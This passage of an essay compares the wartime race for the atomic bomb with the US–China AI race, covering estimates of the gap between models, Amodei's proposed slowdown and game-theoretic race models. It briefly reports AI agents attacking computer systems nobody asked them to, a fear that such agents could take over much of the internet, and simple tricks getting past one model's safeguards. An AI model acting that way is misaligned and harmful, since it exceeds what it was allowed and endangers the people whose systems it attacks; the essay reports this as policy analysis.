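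Theft could also hide a country's progress. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report finding that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from determined states without government help. A country that stole a frontier model would gain its abilities without the purchases, construction and hiring that usually come first. It would still need chips to run the model widely, and it would need people who understood how the model was made in order to improve on it.

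American companies have also become more secretive about their methods. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an academic survey of what AI developers disclose, found that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. This is consistent with growing secrecy, though part of the fall may be due to changes in the questions and in the companies covered. The survey dates from late 2025, so it doesn't cover 2026.

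Chinese companies are more open in the most useful respect, since many of them still release their models' weights. But according to the same survey, developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, could be quite secretive about how they made them. It is therefore easier to find out what a released Chinese model can do than how its developer made it. If Chinese companies began to keep their best models private, Americans would lose their best source of information about Chinese progress. That alone would not show that Beijing had started a crash program, because a company with a very good model has an obvious commercial reason to charge for it.

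Garrison Lovely raised a different concern in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Time, January 2025). Models were improving fast at difficult mathematics, science and programming, but everyday conversation with them changed much less, so the public could easily think progress had stalled. The problem is a lack of expertise more than secrecy. A specialist can still see the improvement by setting harder tests, but a politician who tries a chatbot for ten minutes may not, and has to trust somebody else's account of how good the rival is.

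Progress can also look greater than it is. Missy Cummings, an AI expert quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that advances in AI are relatively easy to fake, and that other countries might then spend heavily trying to match a capability that nobody has. Her argument is most convincing for systems that outsiders see only in demonstrations, such as military ones. A video of a drone swarm does not show how many flights failed or whether a person was steering. Her argument applies much less to open-weight models, which thousands of people can try themselves.

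Even honest measurements leave room for disagreement. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that current assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. They expect rivals to reach different conclusions about who is stronger. During the missile gap, a clear photograph of an empty launch site could settle at least part of an argument, but no single photograph or test score would do the same for AI.

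### Ability, resources and intent

A rival's ability is much easier to judge now than in 1943. Outsiders can reliably establish the least that Chinese AI can do within days of a release, whereas the Allies had to wait until they captured the Germans' letters. The most it can do is still uncertain because companies keep some models to themselves.

A country's resources are also easier to see, because chip sales leave records and data centers are large. But it is still hard to tell how much of these resources goes to AGI without seeing budgets or what the chips are running.

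Intent is not much easier to judge than it was in 1943. Analysts can learn almost nothing about what Chinese leaders have decided from open-weight models and satellite photographs, so they still depend on official plans, spending and spies. One advantage over the Allies is that the United States and China are at peace, so their scientists and officials can still meet. In 1942 the physicists Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf considered sending someone to talk to Heisenberg in Zurich. They dropped the idea because the question itself would have revealed that the Americans were working on a bomb, and proposed kidnapping him instead.

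## Measuring the lead and deciding what it allows

At the end of 1942 the United States was ahead of Germany, but its leaders thought it might be behind. Fermi's reactor in Chicago first ran on 2 December, and Germany still had no working reactor when it surrendered 29 months later. Houghton records that in December 1942 Vannevar Bush still thought the Germans might be six months or a year ahead.

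When Bush made the same guess in June, it was wrong by at most a year for reactors, because the two sides were then roughly level. The Americans moved ahead after that, but his estimate did not change. Goudsmit compared German work in August 1944 to American work in 1940, which would put the American lead at about four years.

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI have a much better basis than wartime estimates of Germany's progress toward a bomb, because outsiders can test the models. The AI estimates still range from about two months to well over a year.

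### How far behind Chinese models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released.

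Other groups used different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes gaps for general ability and for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers cybersecurity. Two government bodies also test Chinese models. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the UK AI Security Institute measured hacking skills in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

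| Ability | Open-weight models compared | Source and date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, December 2026 | about 3 months |
| General | The best at each time since January 2026 | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | about 8 months |
| Visual reasoning | Several | Epoch AI, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
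| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | Barry, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

All of these compare open-weight models with closed ones. They can be used to approximate the gap between China and the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's count.

### Why the estimates differ

The size of the measured lead depends largely on who chooses the tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests, it performed level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests before seeing any results, so it could not pick the ones that made the Chinese model look bad.

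CAISI combined the tests with a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model gets the question right is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to all the results, which put every model on a single scale. The gap is the time since the best American models reached the Chinese model's score. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task, which is a bigger difference than "eight months" may suggest.

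The size of the gap depended on the test. Both models got 96 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition, but a test that the best models have nearly mastered can't show much of a gap. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 got 78 percent and DeepSeek 44. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 8–10 months on private tests and only 4–6 on public ones, which developers can train for. This is a good reason to think three months is too low for general ability, though DeepSeek V4 Pro is an older model than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the gap may really have narrowed since the spring.

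The gap also varies from skill to skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test, the models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20.

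Part of a gap in hacking ability may be deliberate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured its next model's ability to write working attacks and reduced that ability before releasing the weights.

The US lead looks larger when measured by chips than by any of these tests. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one or two years. If every doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, a sevenfold advantage is worth about 10 to 20 months.

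Chinese models are closer than that, so their developers must be making up some of the difference in other ways, such as better algorithms, chips rented abroad or copying. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, and the rest are split among several competing developers. Chip counts are therefore a poor estimate of today's gap in models, but they are more useful for judging which country could increase its computing most if progress came to depend on it.

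### Models that outsiders have not seen

Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese ones do, the public record makes the American lead look too small. The correction is:

true gap = visible gap + US release delay − Chinese release delay

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in May. A Chinese company finishes an equally good one in July and releases it in August. Outsiders see a gap of three months between the releases, but the companies reached that level six months apart. The formula gives the same answer, 3 + 4 − 1 = 6.

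These delays of four months and one month are only illustrative. If they were reversed, a visible gap of three months would mean no real gap (3 + 1 − 4 = 0). Nobody outside the companies knows the actual figures, and they probably differ from model to model.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, and gave access only to selected organizations, so a comparison of publicly available models would have left it out. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, records that the Chinese company Moonshot began selling access to that model on 23 October, 12 days before the date Raschka gives for the release of its weights. Measured from the October date, the gap was 52 days rather than 64. Moonshot's full delay was longer than 12 days, because the company must have had the model for some time before it sold access.

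The correction works only if the released model is as good as the private one. When a company reduces a model's ability in some area before release, as Moonshot did, adjusting the dates can't show how good the private model was in that area.

The tests behind all these figures measure how long ago the American companies had what the Chinese companies have now, but a lead is the time a rival would need to reach what the leader has now. The two are equal only if both sides move at the same speed. The progress the American companies made in the last six months might take a Chinese company nine months if the Americans have sped up, or four if China is now improving faster.

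### Spending a lead on safety

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a large lead would be valuable partly because it would give the leading country time to make its AI systems safe. He thought the most dangerous period would come when AI systems took over AI research and progress became very fast. A country a year or two ahead could then give up some months of its lead to work on safety, but a country only a month or two ahead would have to hurry. He therefore wanted American companies to protect their secrets much better, so that the United States would have enough of a lead to slow down.

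Claude Mythos Preview is a small example of how this can work. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Anthropic, where Fasano and colleagues work, limited the release so that trusted defenders could use the model first, and the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, the paper reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also had strong skills of this kind. Simple tricks got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the paper's simulated tests.

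Defenders thus got a head start of about five months in finding flaws, but that lead is worth less when repairs take weeks to arrive. Epoch AI later showed that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public, but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

Using a national lead to slow down is harder, because no single company holds it. On the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored 53 on an index that Willison quotes. Kimi scored 55, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, did better. An American company that stopped for three months might lose its customers to another American company well before China became a problem. So the companies would have to slow down together, by agreement or by law.

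They would also have to know how large the lead is. If it is six months, spending four of them leaves two, but if it is only the three months that are visible, spending four puts the United States a month behind.

### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a joint slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that he was alarmed by an incident at OpenAI in which a group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally badly behaved group might take over much of the internet.

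He was not asking companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it. His plan has three parts, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
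- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but now there is plenty to study.

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If democracies slow down more than that, he thinks the Chinese projects could pull ahead and then dominate them militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down "absolutely correct".

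Amodei writes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. No test in the table shows a US lead of a year or more, so by his reasoning the United States can't take that much extra time without a bigger lead or an agreement with China.

This explains why Amodei combined a slowdown with tighter controls on chips. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centers abroad. Testifying for his company, Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) had already told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a policy paper, Anthropic claimed that action on export controls and copying might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.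 That would be enough for the slowdown Amodei has in mind, but the forecast comes from a company that competes with Chinese developers.

### The replies

The Chinese commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, collected responses from Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, called the proposal groundless and hostile. He said Amodei accepted that pacing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, yet wanted to restrict China's access to chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

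Xiang identified a real tension between negotiating limits and trying to stay ahead. A government can do both, and a larger lead might give China more reason to agree, but Chinese officials may refuse to discuss a slowdown that looks designed to keep their country behind. Xiao's point is a good reason to check Anthropic's claims about China against other evidence, though it does not show that they are false.

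President Trump objected from the other side. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, reports that he responded with many social media posts, declaring that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy agreed and argued that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. In Leavy's view, the plan threatens both, and China already leads in open-weight models. People had downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months.

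The charge that a slowdown is a gift to China is strongest if the slowdown continues after the lead has run out. Amodei ruled out continuing that long, but nobody can measure the lead well enough to be sure of ending a slowdown in time. Leavy's point about open-weight models is separate. Rules that require an owner to be able to withdraw a dangerous model are hard to apply once anyone can download it. American companies might well lose influence abroad because of such rules, even if the United States kept the best closed models.

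Bauschard accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but he argues that "a Chinese lead in AI" is too vague to justify a race. One country might have the better model while the other uses AI in more factories. He thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, such as by letting it attack computer systems that the other cannot defend. By that standard, a slightly higher place on a general ranking would not matter, and the estimates for cybersecurity are more useful than the overall ones.

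He also warns that a very large American lead could convince Chinese leaders that they were running out of time, and that they might act against Taiwan or American AI projects while they still could. If he is right, the lead of 12 to 24 months that would allow a slowdown could be dangerous to acquire.

### A lead of months

In December 1942 Bush was wrong about which country was ahead, and anyone who had known this could have questioned the need for a crash program against Germany. The AI race is different because every estimate here already puts the United States ahead. An American official who says that China leads needs to explain why all these tests are wrong, or name a field in which it does. But this evidence doesn't show that the United States has years to spare.

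A lead of months is enough to hold back a model for testing or to let defenders use it first, but a pause of several years would require China to slow down too. A small lead can disappear at once if a rival steals a model's weights, whereas a country that stole the design of a bomb in 1945 still had to build plants to produce the enriched uranium or plutonium.

A developer can also copy a stronger model without a break-in, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic says Chinese companies have done this on a large scale, and that this and gaps in export controls have kept them close to the frontier. Holding a model back delays distillation, because other developers can't query it, but doesn't protect it from theft.

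If Anthropic is right about how much Chinese companies copy, slowing down is less dangerous than Amodei's limit implies. A company that depends on American models for its progress would slow down when they did and would struggle to pull ahead. If Chinese developers are close mainly because of their own research, they could continue at full speed, and each month of American delay would shorten the lead by a month. The size of the gap doesn't show which is true. It would help to know how much a Chinese company's next model improves when the company has no new American model to learn from.

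## Counting the cost of assuming the worst

American leaders kept planning for the possibility of a German atomic bomb until late 1944. Whether that worst-case assumption was sensible depends on how much money their own program cost, how much harm it did, and how bad it would have been to face a German bomb without an American one.

### What the United States paid

The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, that was about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, and in the peak year the project took 0.4 percent of US economic output and 1 percent of federal spending. The study wrongly gives 1946 as the peak year. The project spent $939 million in 1944 and only $281 million in 1946, according to monthly accounts that Stan Norris, a biographer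 of Groves, posted in a comment on Wellerstein (2013), *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*

The original estimate for the American atomic bomb project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Actual spending in those years was $1.3 billion, almost nine times as much. Anyone who thought in 1942 that a bomb was cheap protection against Hitler was greatly underestimating its cost.

Wellerstein (2013) calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80 percent of the project's money paid for the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium, and only 4 percent for the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs. The government had to build the plants before it could have even one bomb, so it couldn't get limited protection by spending only a little.

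Brookings' *The costs of the Manhattan Project* compares the cost of the bomb with that of other weapons, in 1996 dollars. The project had cost $20 billion by August 1945. All American tanks cost $64 billion and heavy field artillery $4 billion, so the same money could have paid for nearly a third more tanks or increased heavy artillery sixfold. Still, the project took less than 1 percent of what the United States spent on the war, and it is doubtful that 1 percent more of everything else would have ended the war much sooner.

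The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, but turnover was high. Construction at Hanford lost a fifth of its workforce in an average month. Wellerstein estimates that close to half a million people, about one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945.

Haste made all of this more expensive. Gosling writes that the project put hundreds of millions of dollars into unproven processes because it had to move quickly. The two largest uranium plants at Oak Ridge used different methods and together cost $990 million, about half of the project's spending by the end of 1945. Another $27 million went into heavy-water plants, in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors. Graphite worked, and the project made little use of the heavy water during the war. The heavy-water plants cost several times the 8 million marks that Germany budgeted for all its uranium research.

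Few people could question the project's spending. *Origins of the nuclear black budget* describes Bush's request to Roosevelt at the end of 1942 as an early case of the project's unusual secrecy. In February 1944 the leaders of Congress gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check". They knew almost nothing about the project, so they could hardly ask whether the German threat still justified the money.

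The risks people accepted in haste are harder to count. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, write that the physicist Edward Teller privately urged the government to delay so that scientists could study further whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but Teller and some colleagues still worried until after the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly blame American uncertainty about Germany for the decision to press on, but that uncertainty can explain only the work done before Germany surrendered.

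### An earlier nuclear age

The largest cost may be that the world got nuclear weapons sooner, by perhaps a decade in Belfield's estimate. In *Are you really in a race?* he asks what would have happened if nobody had built a bomb until after Stalin died in March 1953. Early proposals for international control failed partly because of Stalin's distrust, and Belfield thinks they might have done much better after his death. That would have required a delay of nearly eight years, which is most of the decade Belfield estimates.

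The harm done by assuming the worst also depends on how soon the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without the American program. Belfield and Ruhl argue in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it would have taken longer, because Soviet spies would have had no secrets to steal. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union only a year or two. If that is right, a Soviet government that wanted a bomb after the war could have had one by the early 1950s without American help. One of Belfield's readers feared that the Soviet Union would then have been the first country with a bomb and would have used it for conquest.

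Another reader found it hard to imagine anyone arguing for delay during a total war. Belfield replied that the United States could have acted like Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union, which all concluded that a bomb would cost too much and probably come too late. He is right that a crash program was the unusual choice, but the United States was also unusually able to carry one out, since nobody was bombing its factories.

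The war with Japan makes the calculation even harder. Some of Belfield's readers thought an invasion would have killed far more people than the two bombs did, while others doubted that the bombs made Japan surrender. The earlier arrival of nuclear weapons might therefore be the program's greatest harm, or it might not be a harm at all.

### What the program insured against

Fire insurance is not a waste of money just because the house never burns down. American leaders were insuring against a war in which only Hitler had atomic bombs. In such a war, he could have destroyed a city and threatened to destroy more without facing a similar threat.

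An American bomb could not have prevented Germany from building one. It could have deterred Hitler from using his, as Frisch and Peierls hoped in 1940, or ended the war before he had the chance. Either would have been very valuable, but neither was certain, so an American bomb would have given only partial protection against a German one.

Fredrik Lundberg, a reader of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, pointed out that the Allies could also reduce the danger by winning the war before a German bomb was ready or by sabotaging the German program. They did attack the Norwegian heavy-water supply, which cost far less than building Oak Ridge. But sabotage requires a known target, so it would not have reassured anyone who believed Germany had an undiscovered separation plant.

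### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a rival's unopposed success would do 100 units of harm. A crash program costs 2 units in money and adds 5 in danger, the harm the program itself can be expected to do. It cuts the rival's chance of winning by 80 percent. For simplicity, assume that a rival racing unopposed always succeeds and an idle rival never does.

| | Rival is racing | Rival is idle |
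|---|---|---|
| No program | 100 | 0 |
| Crash program | 2 + 5 + 20 = 27 | 2 + 5 = 7 |

Let p be the chance that the rival is racing. The expected loss is 100p without a program and 7 + 20p with one. The program pays if

100p > 7 + 20p

80p > 7

p > 0.0875

So the government should start the program if it thinks there is more than an 8.75 percent chance that the rival is racing. The argument from prudence is most persuasive here, because a fairly small chance of a terrible loss justifies a modest cost.

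If the danger is 40 instead of 5, the program's downside is 42 even if the rival does nothing. The program is then worthwhile only if 80p > 42, or p > 52.5 percent, so the government would have to think the rival is more likely than not to be racing.

The program might also provoke an idle rival into racing, because the rival sees it and takes fright. Suppose this happens half the time. An idle rival then adds an expected loss of 10, which is half of the 20 that remains when a program faces a racing rival. With a danger of 5, the expected loss from the program is

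7 + 20p + 10(1 − p) = 17 + 10p

and the program pays if 90p > 17, or p > 18.9 percent. With a danger of 40, the loss is 52 + 10p and the threshold is 57.8 percent.

| Danger from the program | Threshold if an idle rival stays idle | Threshold if the program provokes it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.75% | 18.9% |
| 40 | 52.5% | 57.8% |

Someone who puts the chance of a race at one in three should support the program if its danger is 5 and oppose it if its danger is 40, with or without provocation. People who disagree about a crash program for AGI may therefore make more progress by debating its danger than by debating who has the burden of proof.

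A danger of 5 could stand for a 5 percent chance of a disaster as bad as the rival's victory, or a 1 percent chance of one five times worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of when countries would choose a moratorium on superintelligence, assumes that a country that races instead of pausing runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If that catastrophe were as bad as losing to the rival, the danger would be 15 and the threshold about 21 percent. But only the danger a government program adds should count, because AI companies would take some of these risks anyway. The danger may be larger for AI than for the bomb because developers could lose control of what they build. Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to collaborate on it.

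Assuming that a racing rival always succeeds overstates the program's value. If an unopposed rival would fail half the time, the program prevents only 40 units of harm instead of 80, so the first threshold doubles to 17.5 percent. With a danger of 40, the program is never worthwhile, even if the rival is certainly racing, because it incurs a loss of 42 to prevent a loss of 40. This matters for the German case, since even an all-out German effort might not have produced a bomb before the war ended.

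### The hindsight objection

Christian Ruhl, who later wrote the Bulletin article with Belfield, told him that his essay suffered from hindsight bias. Ruhl thought the essay should have asked what would have happened if the scientists' worst fears had been correct. He wrote that this was not hard to imagine, and that the Soviet Union did seem about to dominate in rockets when it launched Sputnik.

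In the example, Ruhl's point means that a decision has to be judged by the value of p when it was made. In 1942 Bush thought Germany might be ahead, so his p would easily have exceeded a threshold of 8.75 percent, and probably one of 52.5 percent. Learning in 1945 that Germany had been idle doesn't make his decision a bad one.

Belfield largely agreed in the comments on his essay, but added that accurate information would have been useful in 1942 or 1943, and that it did not stop the work when it arrived in 1944. Ruhl did not dispute either point.

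His objection is a good defense of the people who started the program, but a much weaker defense of those who continued it, because they had to decide again every time they learned something about Germany. Criticizing American leaders for keeping their estimate high after the British had lowered theirs doesn't depend on hindsight, since the Americans had much of the same evidence at the time.

### What it is worth to know

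We can use the same illustrative numbers to put a value on Belfield's first point. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival is racing, and the program costs 2 in money and adds 5 in danger. Without better information, the government expects a loss of 50 if it does nothing and 7 + 10 = 17 if it runs the program, so it runs the program.

Suppose a perfect spy can report whether the rival is racing. If it is, the government runs the program and loses 27. If it isn't, the government does nothing and loses nothing. The average loss is 13.5, so the spy is worth 17 − 13.5 = 3.5 units, which is more than the 2 units of money that the whole program costs.

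The spy is worth far more when the program is dangerous. With a danger of 40, the government loses 50 on average if it does nothing and 52 if it runs the program, so it does nothing. Perfect information reduces the average loss to 31, half of the 62 it loses when the rival is racing, and is therefore worth 19 units. Real intelligence is worth less because it is sometimes wrong.

Information has value only if it could change what somebody does, and in 1939 information about Germany's bomb work could have changed very little. The American government had not yet spent anything on a bomb, and a few thousand dollars for research would have been sensible whatever Germany was doing. Germany had not decided whether to build one either, so a perfect spy in Berlin could have reported that some physicists had started work, but not what the army would decide more than two years later.

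By early 1942 Germany had made its decision about an atomic bomb, and the United States could in principle have discovered that decision before spending heavily on its own. The table shows how much the United States could still have saved at three later dates, based on the monthly accounts that Norris posted under Wellerstein's article.

| Date | What was known or could have been | Spent so far | Later spending, to August 1945 |
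|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1942 | The German army had given up the project | $16 million | $1,738 million |
| End of 1943 | British officials were concluding that Germany had no large program | $361 million | $1,394 million |
| End of November 1944 | The Alsos mission had reached Strasbourg | $1,226 million | $529 million |

A convincing report at the end of 1942 that Germany was not close to a bomb could have saved nearly all the money spent on the Manhattan Project. A year later it could still have saved about four-fifths, and by the time Goudsmit read the letters in Strasbourg, less than a third. These are upper limits, because canceling contracts costs money and some officials wanted the bomb for use against Japan.

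The Manhattan Project still spent its last $529 million after information arrived that Germany was not racing to build a bomb. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government AGI project keep the option to stop pursuing AGI quickly, with rules for pausing that leaders agree on in advance. She worries that the work may prove unsafe, but the same rules would help if the rival turned out not to be racing.

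### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

A better estimate cannot hurt a government that is deciding alone and uses the estimate sensibly, but it can when a rival is also learning and reacting. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of an AI race in which more information can make everyone worse off.

Each team in the model has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

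score = c − s

and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. With probability s the AI works as intended, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

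If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second team:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. It uses its whole lead for safety and no more, which is the limit Amodei set for democracies in September 2026. In a close race, the leader has very little lead to use for safety.

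The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or spoil a victory it would have had anyway. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, even a very strong team cuts corners if a rival is close behind.

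The result depends on enmity (e). With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if both teams know everything. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest more sharing in some races and more secrecy in others, but warn that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

Their model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their version, two states have scores k₁ and k₂, and the first wins with probability

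e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and m measures how decisive the race is. If one state is ahead by 0.5, it wins 62 percent of the time when m = 1 and more than 99 percent of the time when m = 10.

This changes whether public information makes the race safer. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. In a very decisive race the second effect is stronger, because a small gain in speed almost guarantees victory. When luck matters more, cutting corners helps little, and public information makes the race safer overall. In the main example, with high enmity, the switch happens at about m = 6.

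They illustrate this with two historical cases. Khrushchev boasted about his missiles without showing them, and the Americans, who believed they were behind, hurried to build more. The authors think credible information about Soviet forces might have prevented this. Sputnik was public proof of a close rival, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite. Both cases fit the model, but they don't test it, because the authors chose them as illustrations.

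*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game is a poor substitute for a government with advisers and laws, but the result supports the worry that telling people they are losing makes them take more risks.

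Companies may keep racing even when they know the danger. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another mathematical model, finds that companies hold back when the risk grows as the technology advances, but that a constant risk can't stop the race, even if it is severe. It also finds that doubts about whether rivals are rational can make a ruinous race unavoidable.

The models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu and their colleagues both assume that everyone is already racing, so the information in them is about who is ahead. Belfield advised finding out whether there is a race at all. Learning that there is no race can remove the reason for a crash program, and neither model shows that this knowledge would be harmful. Better information about who was ahead would probably also have helped in 1943, because the United States was far ahead of Germany, and a leader that knows it has a large lead can be more careful.

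AI is a harder case, because the leading American and Chinese models are only months apart. Intelligence might show that Beijing has no crash program for AGI, which would be reassuring. It might also show that a Chinese company is eight weeks behind, and an American company that heard this might shorten its safety tests. The harm from that would depend on how much a small lead matters. If the first company to automate AI research could pull away from everyone else, as Aschenbrenner expected, a small lead would matter a great deal and news of a close rival would be dangerous. So far other companies have usually caught up within months, which suggests that small leads matter much less.

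## Differences between a bomb and AI that change the decision

In the worked example, a one-in-three chance that a rival was racing justified a crash program if the program's danger was 5, but not if it was 40. AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that change both this danger and the harm of coming second. Most of these differences make a race to AGI harder to justify than the race against Germany, though a few make it easier.

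### War and peace

When the United States committed to building a bomb in 1942, it was already at war with Germany, which had conquered most of Europe. The program therefore could not start a war between them, and they had no trade or diplomacy left for it to damage. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, an essay by Martin and Halina from about 2019, argues that the Nazi threat gave the project an urgency that no worry about AI quite matches.

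The United States and China are at peace, trade with each other, even in some advanced AI chips, and can negotiate. An American crash program could therefore do more damage to relations than one aimed at a wartime enemy. Rendall and colleagues point out that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

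Countries at peace can also reduce the danger by less demanding means, such as sharing safety technology. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. Rendall and colleagues think countries could likewise share methods of controlling AI, because nobody gains when a rival loses control of its weapons or its AI.

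Peace strengthens the case for an early start in one respect. The Allies could end the German danger by winning the war, but the United States could not end a Chinese one by defeating a nuclear-armed China. It would therefore have fewer ways to recover if it found out too late that China was about to build a decisive AI system. But this matters only if coming second would be a disaster, whereas a crash program could provoke a conflict whether or not that is true.

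### A weapon and a general technology

The builders of the atomic bomb knew what they were trying to make. Martin and Halina explained that physicists had worked out the main principles before the project began, which left a huge but well-defined engineering problem. They saw no similarly well-defined problem in AI, where people did not even agree on how to recognize AGI. They thought AI was more like the electrical grid, which began in the private sector, grew piece by piece and had effects almost everywhere.

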